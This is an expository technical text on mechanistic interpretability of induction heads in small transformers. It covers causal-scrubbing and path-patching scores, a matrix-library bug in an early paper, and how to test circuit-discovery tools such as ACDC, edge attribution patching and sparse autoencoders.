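They tested the model on web text, not random tokens, and measured its loss only after tokens from a fixed list. To make the list, they compared predictions from word-pair statistics with predictions that also used repetition. The second method raised the probability of B after A for each time B had followed A earlier in the text, and lowered it for each time another token had. The list contains the tokens after which the second method predicted better on average. They didn't check whether repetition gave the right answer in each case, so the test includes cases where induction fails.

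The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the two induction heads received an unrelated text as input, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is how much the heads contribute, and the team scored each explanation by how much of it remained:

loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the explanation) / 0.053

A score of 100% means the average loss is as low as the original model's, and 0% means the explanation does no better than feeding the induction heads unrelated text.

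They first tested the three parts of the standard account separately. For the queries, they kept only the current token's own vector and took all first-layer output from another text, which recovered 51% of the loss. The same test for the values recovered 90%. For the keys, they kept only what L0H0 reads from the previous position and took even the strength of its attention from another text, which recovered 79%.

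All three restrictions together recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. This is close to the product of the three separate scores (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36), so an explanation whose parts are each fairly accurate can still be poor as a whole. The team had asked some of the researchers behind the work on induction heads and in-context learning to predict the score, and their guesses were roughly right.

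The team then revised the explanation four times. An appendix adds a fifth version. The table gives the percentage of loss recovered.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Add the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
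| 3. Keep four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Describe three of those heads more simply | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The first revision accounts for many first-layer heads attending partly to the current token. These heads add a predictable transformation of that token to the stream, which the induction heads can learn to read. Heads other than L0H0 also attend partly to the previous token. The revised explanation includes these effects but takes the attention patterns from another text, so the induction heads can't use how those patterns vary with context.

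The second revision allows for longer matches. When two or three tokens in a row match an earlier passage, the earlier continuation is more likely to be right than when only one matches. The team tried several window lengths, and three tokens was the shortest that captured nearly all of the benefit.

The third revision concerns L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5, which often attend to every copy of the current token in the text. In the first layer of this model, attending to another copy gives the same output as attending to the current token. But the copies are in different places in each text, so an attention pattern borrowed from another text misses most of them. The team therefore ran these three heads and L0H0 without replacement when computing queries and keys. This recovered 91%, the highest score, partly because it left more of the model intact. The revised explanation leaves out which information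 from those heads matters.

The fourth revision restores some of that detail. For the queries, it treats L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5 as if they attended only to the current token, and takes the rest of their real output from another text. For the keys, it returns to the second revision. The total falls to 86%, but this is arguably the better result because the explanation is much more specific.

The 89% figure in the study's introduction comes from the fifth version, not from any of the four main revisions. L0H0 doesn't always attend to the previous token. It behaves differently around certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a full stop. The fifth version takes L0H0's attention only from positions of the same type, either typical or atypical.

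These results come from one small model, but its design rules out one explanation for the textbook account's poor score, an alternative mechanism in which an earlier head passes on the position of the previous copy. That mechanism would require the model to write position information directly into the residual stream, but this model uses it only to compute attention. The missing 65% therefore probably comes from a richer version of the textbook mechanism, along with other things the heads do.

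### A stricter measure

An explanation's errors can cancel out in the average loss. If an explanation makes the loss 0.5 higher on one token and 0.5 lower on another, the average doesn't change, although the explanation is wrong about both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in loss across tokens.

In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, for example, "Newport Folk" appeared once, so the model predicted "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the next word was "Jazz". Under an incomplete explanation, the model was worse at induction and so gave "Jazz" a higher probability. This would make the explanation look better if it were judged by average loss.

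Their model appears to be the same one, with the same layout, training text and head numbers. They tested it on all of the first 300 tokens in each of 100,000 web texts, not just those where repetition tends to help.

| Explanation | Share of the heads' effect explained |
|---|---|
| Textbook account | 28.2% |
| Add first-layer heads at the relevant positions | 48.6% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 55.2% |
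| Let the keys of L1H5 depend on the token it attends to | 73.5% |

For the textbook account, the values again scored highest at 64.1%, followed by the keys at 53.3% and the queries at 48.7%. By both measures, which used different selections of tokens, the textbook account captures roughly a third of what these heads do in ordinary text, and its description of the queries is the least complete part.

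The last step in the table reflects a second behaviour. L1H5 seems to attend to some words because they are likely to be repeated, even when the current token matches nothing. It repeatedly attends to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this parroting. Parroting requires the head's keys to contain information about the token at their own position as well as the one before it.

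They tested this idea on two narrower sets of tokens, using the explanation from the third row. On tokens where induction is useful, 0.219 of the 0.907 effect was unexplained, so the explanation covered about 76%. On less common words that had already appeared in the text, 0.777 of 1.444 was unexplained, so it covered about 46%. We would expect this gap if the missing part were parroting. However, the same calculation gives 44% for the full dataset, not the 55.2% in the table, so these figures may not be comparable with the main results.

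Even the best explanation leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained, and a high score wouldn't prove that an explanation is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that decides by majority vote among identical components. An explanation that includes just over half of them reproduces every decision but leaves out the other components. They also caution that a score applies only to the kind of text tested. The textbook account's scores of 28% and 35% may therefore not hold on repeated random tokens, where there is less opportunity for parroting.

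### The bug in the first account

The bug in the matrix library of Elhage and colleagues made the first published example of an induction circuit look simpler than it was. To measure how strongly an earlier head feeds a later head's keys, they meant to compute the size of the product

W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V

where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. The library moved a factor from one end to the other, for example giving W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ. A small case shows why this is wrong. Let P be a two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let R have its only 1 in the top left. Then PR is zero but RP equals P. Both products have the same trace and eigenvalues, but only one of them has size zero.

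In the correction on the paper's page, Chris Olah, one of its authors, explains that the faulty calculation measured how far the induction head's query uses the part of the stream that the previous-token head writes to, which is the link the textbook account predicts. The bug affected only one diagram, and a notice above it points to the correction. But the main text still says that only one first-layer head feeds the later heads to any significant degree, so anyone who takes the expected circuit from the main text alone will get the uncorrected version.

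The error could have undermined more than the diagram, because Elhage and colleagues had used this measure to choose which heads to study. They then checked whether the matrices that match queries with keys had positive eigenvalues, as matching identical tokens requires. The faulty measure uses only the size of a product, so reversing the sign of W_Q would leave it the same but turn positive eigenvalues into negative ones. Selecting heads with this measure therefore couldn't have produced the positive eigenvalues, and that evidence is still valid.

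Olah has since said that he and his colleagues misunderstood the induction heads in that model because of the bug, which was in a library he had written. But he doesn't think the later findings overturn the general idea. The original paper called a single previous-token head the minimal way to build an induction head and mentioned models whose heads match further back. He also isn't surprised that induction heads do some general copying, since the paper introduced them as a kind of copying head. He thinks most induction heads still mainly do induction, though he bases this on an informal look at many examples.

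This is a fair defence of the original idea, because the causal-scrubbing results mostly add detail to the mechanism and don't show that the heads do many unrelated things. It is a weaker defence of using the textbook circuit as an answer key, which is usually the minimal version. Two of the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model also read from a head that attends to several recent tokens, and the model in the scrubbing study matches on three tokens. A tool that reported such a link would be right in both models but would score lower against the minimal circuit.

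### The case for induction heads as the best-supported circuit

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on induction heads is much more favourable. Mechanistic Validity is a website that grades published claims about circuits, and the case study calls the claim about induction heads arguably the strongest in the field. The case study names no author, so readers can judge it only by its arguments. The website last updated the classification behind its grades in May 2026.

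Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* grades the induction-head claim "Triangulated", which means that several independent kinds of evidence agree. Only two claims rank higher, and both concern small artificial models. Indirect object identification and greater-than are one level lower, at "causally suggestive". The case study lists six confirmed predictions, including where the heads attend, what they copy, their link to a previous-token head and their abrupt appearance during training.

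The comparative conclusion is convincing. It agrees with the formal tests by Shi and colleagues, in which the induction circuit did better than the other circuits from trained models. Evidence from weights, attention patterns and interventions all supports the same basic mechanism, which is true of few other circuits.

Some of the case study's more specific verdicts don't hold up. It says the mechanism has exactly two components and no redundancy, but later acknowledges that larger models have redundant induction heads. Singh and colleagues found redundancy even in a two-layer model. The case study also says patching the single route from the previous-token head through the induction head is enough to restore the behaviour, but in the scrubbing study, an explanation limited to that route and the direct token inputs recovered 35%. The case study doesn't mention this result or the path-patching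 paper's 28.2%, although Mechanistic Validity lists causal scrubbing among the methods its framework covers.

Elhage and colleagues chose the heads from a calculation on the weights, and the work on learning curves came later. According to the case study, the evidence is especially strong because researchers noticed the behaviour in learning curves and then confirmed it from the weights, but this reverses the actual order. The kinds of evidence still agree, but the researchers who studied learning curves already knew what to look for.

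Under the framework's own rule, a claim is only as strong as its weakest part. The case study of induction heads notes that nobody has directly tested for confounding by systematically comparing methods, but it calls this a gap in reporting rather than in evidence. That seems too generous, given how much results can depend on the choice of corrupted input and measure.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a related criticism of the whole field. They examined ten interpretability papers, and none had a section stating the assumptions under which its results would support a causal claim. They argue that a good test score doesn't by itself identify the mechanism. For induction, recovering 86% of the loss shows that, on that kind of text, the model can mostly do without the information the team removed, but it doesn't show that the remaining parts work as the explanation describes.

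### What to expect from a tool

The parts of the account are reliable to different degrees, so a tool test should hold them to different standards.

| Part of the account | Reasonable expectation |
|---|---|
| The head attends to the token after the earlier match | Firm, on repeated random tokens |
| The head copies that token, mainly from the token's own vector | Firm, with small contributions from first-layer heads |
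| A previous-token head feeds the keys | Firm in small models without MLPs, but other heads that read recent tokens may also contribute |
| The query comes from the current token | Firm that this token matters, but not that its own vector is the only source |
| The complete list of connections | No single correct answer |

Elhage and colleagues provide separate evidence that first-layer heads contribute little to an induction head's values. When they held all attention patterns fixed and removed the effects that pass through the values of a first-layer head and then a second-layer head, the loss in their two-layer model changed only slightly. A tool's result showing a large contribution from first-layer heads to an induction head's values therefore needs checking, while a similar result for the queries is much more likely to be right.

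There is no correct list of connections, partly because different sets can do the same job. Makou and colleagues repeatedly extracted copying circuits from Pythia models under the same conditions and got different connections each time, but found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed anything different. Researchers can still reasonably require a tool to find the link from a previous-token head to the induction head's keys, provided the inputs can reveal it. They should patch any additional link separately and count it as a false positive only if patching in both directions has no effect.

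The textbook account's low scores can also help test a new program for scoring explanations. The programmer could run it on a two-layer model of the same kind, using ordinary web text and the textbook account as the explanation. The score should be around 30%, depending on the measure and the choice of tokens. If the program gives 95%, it is probably leaving connections in place that it should have replaced. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

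There is no comparable expected figure for larger models. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, but variance explained is not the same quantity as recovered loss, and the estimate covers many kinds of circuit. To test a scoring program on GPT-2 small, a researcher would first have to measure how much the textbook account explains in that model, using a method other than the program being tested.

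## Testing automatic circuit discovery

Patching connections by hand is slow. GPT-2 small has about 33,000 of them if each head's query, key and value count separately, and the researcher has to decide after every result which one to patch next. Automatic circuit discovery leaves this search to a program that takes a model and a set of prompts and returns a list of connections. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced probably the best-known such program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), and tested it on behaviours including induction.

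### How ACDC searches

ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one can read what the earlier one writes. The user supplies prompts that trigger the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. ACDC then

1. runs the model on the corrupted prompts and saves every internal value;
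2. starts at the output and takes the edges leading into it one at a time;
3. replaces what travels along that edge with the saved corrupted value, keeps all earlier removals in place, and runs the model on the normal prompts;
4. removes the edge permanently if the predictions get worse by less than τ, and otherwise restores it;
5. moves back to the next node and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

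To measure "worse", ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the pruned one. If the full model gives token v the probability p_v and the pruned model gives it q_v, then

KL divergence = Σ_v p_v ln(p_v / q_v)

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical. If the probability of the repeated token falls from 80% to 40% and the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the divergence is 0.33.

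The numbers below are made up, but they show how a run on a two-layer model might go with τ = 0.1.

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1H2 to the output | 0.00 | 0.02 | remove |
| L1H3 to the output | 0.02 | 0.09 | remove |
| L1H5 to the output | 0.09 | 0.95 | keep |
| L0H0 to the keys of L1H5 | 0.09 | 0.80 | keep |
| L0H4 to the keys of L1H5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | remove |

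The final divergence of 0.16 is above the threshold because τ limits the damage from each removal, not the total. In a model with thousands of edges, the small effects of many removals can add up until the circuit predicts quite differently from the full model.

Conmy and colleagues also tried other measures, such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. But a pruned model can have a larger logit difference than the full model, for instance after losing heads that suppress the right answer. When an early version of ACDC maximised this difference on the indirect object task, the difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run. KL divergence penalises departures from the full model in either direction and doesn't require anyone to specify the right answer.

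### Faster alternatives

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it considers. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, a coarse search that didn't separate queries, keys and values took eight minutes on a data-centre GPU, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

Subnetwork probing learns a mask, which gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its normal and corrupted outputs. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, using a loss that penalizes both departures from the original predictions and every component that stays on. At the end, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1.

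Head-importance pruning doesn't search at all. It estimates from gradients how much a measure F would change if a component C produced its corrupted output, and keeps the k components with the highest scores:

importance of C = average of |(C(x) − C(x′))ᵀ ∂F/∂C(x)|

where x is the normal prompt and x′ the corrupted one.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of an edge from u to v as

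score = (x_u − x_u′)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u and x_u′ are the normal and corrupted values at the start of the edge, and the last factor is the gradient of the measure L at its end. One backward pass gives the score of every edge, which makes the method practical for models with billions of parameters.

EAP can't use KL divergence, as O'Neill and Bui (2024) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. The divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient there is zero too. To run EAP on induction, a researcher has to choose a different measure, such as the logit of the repeated token minus the logit of another token.

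Gradients are also misleading when a head's attention is saturated, which is often true of induction heads. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and normal values. Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default.

### The induction test

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the two-layer attention-only model from the path-patching study, where L0H0 is the previous-token head and L1H5 and L1H6 are the induction heads. They used 40 sequences of 300 tokens from web text that contained a repeated pair A B … A B. They measured KL divergence only on the model's prediction of the second B, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

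The model's graph has 305 edges, a total one can reproduce by counting.

| Edges | Number |
|---|---|
| Into the output, from 16 heads and the input | 17 |
| Into the queries, keys and values of 8 second-layer heads, from 8 earlier heads and the input | 216 |
| Into the queries, keys and values of 8 first-layer heads, from the input | 24 |
| From each head's query, key and value into the head itself | 48 |

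For five other tasks, Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how many edges it shared with a published circuit. They didn't do this for induction because they didn't count it among the behaviours with a circuit known from end to end. That seems right, since the textbook account explains only about a third of what the induction heads in this model do on ordinary text, and scoring against it would have penalised a tool for finding the rest.

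They instead ran each method at many settings and plotted the KL divergence of each circuit against its number of edges. Of two circuits with the same number of edges, the one with the lower divergence is better. With zero ablation, ACDC did slightly better than learned masks and head-importance pruning for circuits with more than about 20 edges.

Counted the same way, the textbook circuit with both induction heads also has about 20 edges, so ACDC's lead is in circuits larger than the textbook one. The comparison also somewhat favoured ACDC. The two rival methods choose whole components, and Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between the chosen components as part of the circuit. Even if a rival method picked the right heads, its edge count included connections that the method had not identified as important.

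The better evidence that ACDC works comes from the circuits it found. At a threshold of about 0.56, they included L0H0, L1H5 and L1H6, whether ACDC replaced activations with corrupted values or with zeros. At the start of a search, this threshold lets ACDC remove an edge even if that cuts the probability of the repeated token from 80% to 30%. Any edge that survives must therefore matter a great deal, but the search could easily remove finer parts of the mechanism, such as matching on the last three tokens.

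The order in which ACDC tries the edges also affected the result. By default, it goes through the heads of a layer from the highest number to the lowest. Conmy and colleagues found that going from lowest to highest was important for getting better circuits on induction. Head numbers are arbitrary, so neither order is more correct. A researcher studying an unexplained behaviour would have less evidence for choosing between the results. Running the search in several orders and comparing the circuits would at least show how much the order matters.

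### A model that cannot do induction

A method that searches through many possible circuits may find one that fits well by chance. To check for this, Conmy and colleagues made "reset networks" by shuffling the query, key and value matrices in each layer of the trained model. The shuffling disrupts what the heads do but keeps some general properties, such as the average size of the internal values.

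They then ran each method on the scrambled model, with the trained model's predictions as the target. Since the scrambled model can't do induction, no part of it should be able to reproduce those predictions.

All the methods came much closer to the target on the trained model than on the scrambled one, so all of them were detecting something real. But head-importance pruning and learned masks also lowered the divergence on the scrambled model when they used zeros, and learned masks did so to some extent with corrupted values as well. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

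The scrambled model can probably get closer to the target without induction. Shuffling the attention matrices leaves the direct route from input to output intact, and that route alone can predict which words commonly follow which. Switching off heads whose output is now meaningless would stop them from interfering with those predictions. The curve for a scrambled model can therefore fall even if the tool hasn't invented a circuit, and it serves as the baseline for the real one. If a tool using 40 edges reaches a divergence of 0.3 on the trained model and 0.4 on the scrambled one, very little of its success has to do with induction.

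### Redundant connections

ACDC can also miss connections that are really there. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny model in which two heads feed an OR gate, so that either head is enough to produce the output:

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

When x and y are both 1, the output is 1. If ACDC first sets x to 0, the output is still 1, so ACDC removes the edge from x. If it then sets y to 0, the output falls to 0, so it keeps the edge from y. ACDC therefore reports only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of the search.

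Head-importance pruning found neither input, because at x = y = 1 a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Learned masks found one input, along with several parts that do nothing. Averaging gradients, as EAP-IG does, should help. As both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each input would get a score of 0.5.

Real models have versions of this problem. The small model that Singh and colleagues studied had three previous-token heads feeding its induction heads. If any one of them is enough, ACDC will discard the first two it tests.

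Heads that contribute to the same answer cause a similar difficulty, as in the earlier example of four identical heads that each add 2 to the correct label's lead.

| Heads left | KL divergence | Rise from the last removal |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 0 | – |
| Three | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| One | 0.125 | 0.108 |
| None | 0.690 | 0.566 |

With a threshold of τ = 0.01, ACDC keeps three of these heads. It keeps two with τ = 0.05 and only one with τ = 0.2. Because the heads are identical, the threshold determines how many ACDC keeps, and the search order determines which ones. When such a tool leaves out a known induction head, one should therefore check whether the tool would have kept that head if the search had reached it last.

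### The choice of replacement value

Conmy and colleagues repeated their experiments with zeros in place of corrupted values. On induction, all three methods generally found better-scoring circuits with zeros. The researchers weren't sure why, since zeros should do more damage. They suggested that zeros may especially disrupt components that work against the behaviour.

Five of the tasks have a published circuit, so the edges a method finds can be compared directly with the published ones. The threshold was varied to plot the share of correct edges a method found against the share of wrong edges it included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. Three of the tasks are from trained models: indirect object identification, greater-than, and a docstring task in which a four-layer model completes the description of a Python function with the name of its next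 argument. The other two are compiled programs.

| Task | ACDC, corrupted values | ACDC, zeros | Learned masks, corrupted values | Learned masks, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Compiled: proportions | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Compiled: reversing a list | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

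ACDC recovers both compiled programs perfectly when it replaces activations with zeros, but does badly on them when it uses corrupted values instead. In the trained models, corrupted values always work better, and ACDC with zeros is hardly better than guessing on the indirect object task.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use known circuits to choose a tool's settings. Zeros work better on the compiled programs and the induction test, so a researcher who relied on those would pick the setting that does worse on all three published circuits from trained models. A test on induction can show that a tool works with a given setting, but not that the setting is good for other behaviours.

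### What overlap with a published circuit measures

Overlap is easy to understand, but it assumes that the published circuit is accurate. Published circuits usually describe groups of heads and how the groups connect, so researchers have to convert the description into a list of edges. For the indirect object task, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in any group connected to it, and added the links with MLPs. This gave 1,041 edges, most of which nobody had tested individually. For the greater-than task, a literal reading would have included so many connections from earlier layers to a few heads that they made up more than half of the circuit. As a compromise, the researchers included only the connections from early MLPs.

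How successful a run looks depends on what one counts. In one run on the greater-than task, ACDC returned 68 edges. All of them were in the answer key, and they covered all five types of component in the published circuit. But the key has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

The docstring task has a more serious problem.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Lead of the correct name |
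|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, close match to the published circuit | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, larger circuit | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

When run on its own, the published circuit gives a higher score to a wrong name than to the right one. The researchers who proposed it had no software for testing individual edges, so they couldn't have known this. The ACDC circuit that overlaps most with the published one fails in the same way. The larger ACDC circuit still does the task, but it ranks lower on overlap because it contains many edges that the published circuit lacks.

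### What faithfulness measures

Scoring a circuit by faithfulness doesn't require a known circuit for comparison, but a circuit can be faithful simply because it contains most of the model. O'Neill and Bui, for example, used induction to show how to evaluate their 2024 method, now mainly of historical interest, without a known circuit.

The method takes a few prompts that require the circuit and a few similar ones that don't. It records the output of every head, trains a small sparse autoencoder on these outputs, and keeps only the index of each output's most active feature as a code. If a head produces many codes that occur only on the prompts that require the circuit, the method includes that head in the circuit. Training the autoencoder takes only about ten prompts, and the method runs in seconds on GPT-2 small and requires no ablation.

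For induction, the prompts were ten random tokens followed by the same ten again, and the comparison prompts had ten new tokens in place of the repeat. O'Neill and Bui used the same two-layer model as Conmy and colleagues and replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with zeros. As their method added more of the model to the circuit, the divergence fell about as fast as with ACDC. They found this encouraging because ACDC tries to minimise divergence and their method doesn't.

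When they counted heads, though, the divergence came close to zero only at 12 to 15 heads. They took this as a sign that the method is good at leaving out unimportant heads, but the model has only 16, so a selection of 15 omits just one, and most single heads in this model aren't induction heads. The textbook account attributes most of the induction behavior to three heads, so it matters more how soon the method adds those three. Comparing its curve with the curve for heads added in random order would also show how much its ranking contributes.

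### When the two scores disagree

Seth and colleagues reported both scores in a test of CircuitKIT, their library for finding and evaluating circuits. They ran six methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The patching score measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted value, and the ablation score measures how much remains when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. They measured overlap by comparing each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit.

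| Method | Patching | Ablation | Published heads in the top 15 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP (another way of averaging gradients) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit (learned mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T (tracks each component's contribution forwards) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

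For these methods, overlap with the published heads and ablation score don't predict each other. EAP and CD-T are about equally faithful, but EAP's top 15 heads include nine of the published ones and CD-T's include none. EAP-GP has the best overlap but a poor ablation score.

Part of the disagreement between EAP and CD-T comes from the answer key. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLPs, and the key contains only attention heads, so at most three of the 15 could have matched it. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads when they traced this circuit, so we can't use the key to judge whether CD-T is wrong about the MLPs. The problem doesn't arise for induction in an attention-only model, but it would in GPT-2 small, where the textbook circuit also leaves out the MLPs.

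The two scores also cover different sets of components, since overlap is measured on the top 15 and faithfulness on the whole circuit. The setting that Seth and colleagues used kept about 70% of the components in the other models for which they give numbers. In GPT-2 small, that would be about 109 of 156. A random selection of that size would contain about ten of the 15 published heads, so CD-T's full circuit may well contain some too. Large circuits also tend to be fairly faithful regardless of which components they contain. In a related test on the same task, EAP-IG's circuit scored only 2.1 times as high as a random one of equal size.

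The experiment therefore shows that methods with similar faithfulness can rank components very differently. It is much weaker evidence that two separate circuits can each do the task. ACDC's low scores are also weak evidence against it. ACDC chooses edges and decides how many to keep, and Seth and colleagues attribute its result to forcing that choice into a fixed number of components. They also ran the comparison with a single random seed.

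### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou and colleagues provide stronger evidence that overlap can be low even when nothing is wrong. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition for comparison. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

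The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger. Even so, the models don't seem to have a separate mechanism for rare tokens. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal values between common and rare tokens also made little difference. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization". They think that when several edges can do the same job, small differences between the prompts determine which of them the search removes.

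A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have detected a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant that the model should use induction, and another meant that it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The same analysis then correctly found that the circuits differed in their edges and in what they did.

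The transfer test could still have missed small differences, since it could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, so they could miss position-level differences in how a model treats rare tokens. Even so, if two runs of a tool on induction return different edges, or one run returns edges that aren't in the textbook circuit, it would be premature to call either result an error. One should first check whether the circuits behave differently, keeping only the selected edges and not every outgoing connection of the selected components.

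Makou and colleagues suggest extracting the circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This should remove much of the noise, and their shared edges performed well. However, it could fail when heads are interchangeable. If any one of three previous-token heads is enough and the search order varies at random, each will appear in about a third of the runs. A majority vote would then drop all three, leaving the circuit with no previous-token head. Reporting how often each edge appears would avoid this, because three heads that each appear in a third of the runs, and never together, are easy to recognise as substitutes.

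## Testing tools that break down or display attention

Circuit-search programs return heads and connections, which a researcher can compare with a published list. Other tools return features, directions in a matrix, or pictures of where a head attends. Before testing one of these tools, a researcher has to work out what induction should look like in its output.

| Tool | What it returns | What it should show on induction |
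|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | Features active in a layer's output | Features for a token that is about to be repeated, written mainly by induction heads |
| Query-key attributions | Pairs of features that raise an attention score | The current token paired with "the token before this was the same one" |
| HeadVis | Scores and pictures of each head's attention | Attention to the token after the earlier occurrence |
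| Susceptibilities | Numbers linking heads to pieces of text | Induction heads that respond alike to repeated text |

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector z, before the output matrix mixes them. They then trained an autoencoder to rebuild z from a few features at a time:

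z ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Each d_i is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and f_i measures how active the feature is. At any one position, nearly all the f_i are zero. Since every head has its own stretch of z, each direction splits into one piece per head, and the lengths of the pieces indicate which head writes the feature:

share of head k in feature i = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

Kissane and colleagues closely studied one feature in GELU-2L, a small two-layer language model. The feature activates when repetition suggests that "board" comes next, for example at a second "black" after "blackboard" has appeared. On repeated random tokens, it activated only where "board" was the next token to be repeated. It did not activate after "ran her fingernails on a chalk", where "board" is likely without any repetition, but it did once the researchers added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.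 Head L1H6, an induction head, accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activity.

The handmade sentences were a good check of this one feature because they distinguish induction from the simpler explanation that the feature predicts "board" for any reason. Kissane and colleagues then looked for other induction features among the 586 with at least 60% of their weight in L1H6. They tested whether each feature was inactive the first time its token followed another and active when the pair recurred. Of the 586, 450 passed more than 60% of the time, compared with only 3 of 500 features that had less than 10% of their weight in L1H6.

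The remaining 136 features aren't necessarily errors, since L1H6 may have other functions or the test may be too strict. This is hard to judge. For example, many of the "board" feature's weaker activations occurred where a simple text search found no repeat, but when Kissane and colleagues read these cases, they found that some were looser forms of induction.

In the textbook account, one head applies one rule to every token, whereas the autoencoder produced hundreds of features, each for a different token. The two are compatible because an autoencoder feature is a single direction and can't represent a rule that copies thousands of different tokens.

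In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found a way to group induction features. They trained a multi-token transcoder, in which each feature moves between positions using its own mix of a layer's existing attention patterns. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had nearly identical mixes. Clustering features by these mixes can therefore recover something close to the single induction rule, so a tester should count each cluster as one result.

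### Long and short matches

Olsson and colleagues noticed that models contain many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. Kissane and colleagues used their features to look for differences between two of these heads in GPT-2 small, L5H1 and L5H5. The ten features most closely tied to L5H1 included some that responded when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. This suggested that L5H1 specialises in long matches and L5H5 mostly handles short ones.

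The researchers also tested, without the autoencoder, whether head L5H1 needs a longer match than head L5H5. On random tokens, L5H1's average attention to the induction target was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 for longer matches. L5H5's average was already about 0.7 when one token matched. The researchers then took real passages of the form A B C … A B and replaced the second A with a random token, so that only B matched. L5H1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still averaged 0.43.

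This new finding about the heads is convincing because the evidence consists of ordinary attention measurements. The finding is weaker evidence that the autoencoder is a reliable tool. One confirmed hypothesis shows that the features can lead researchers to a true hypothesis, but not how often they lead to false ones.

The finding also affects the standard test. When a block of 32 random tokens repeats, only the first token of the second copy has a one-token match. At the other 31 positions, two or more tokens match. That is probably why L5H1 and L5H5 had similar scores in the developer's corrected run. L5H5 would probably score higher on a test with a single repeated pair, such as the one in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. So if one tool finds L5H1 and another doesn't, the difference may come from the test text.

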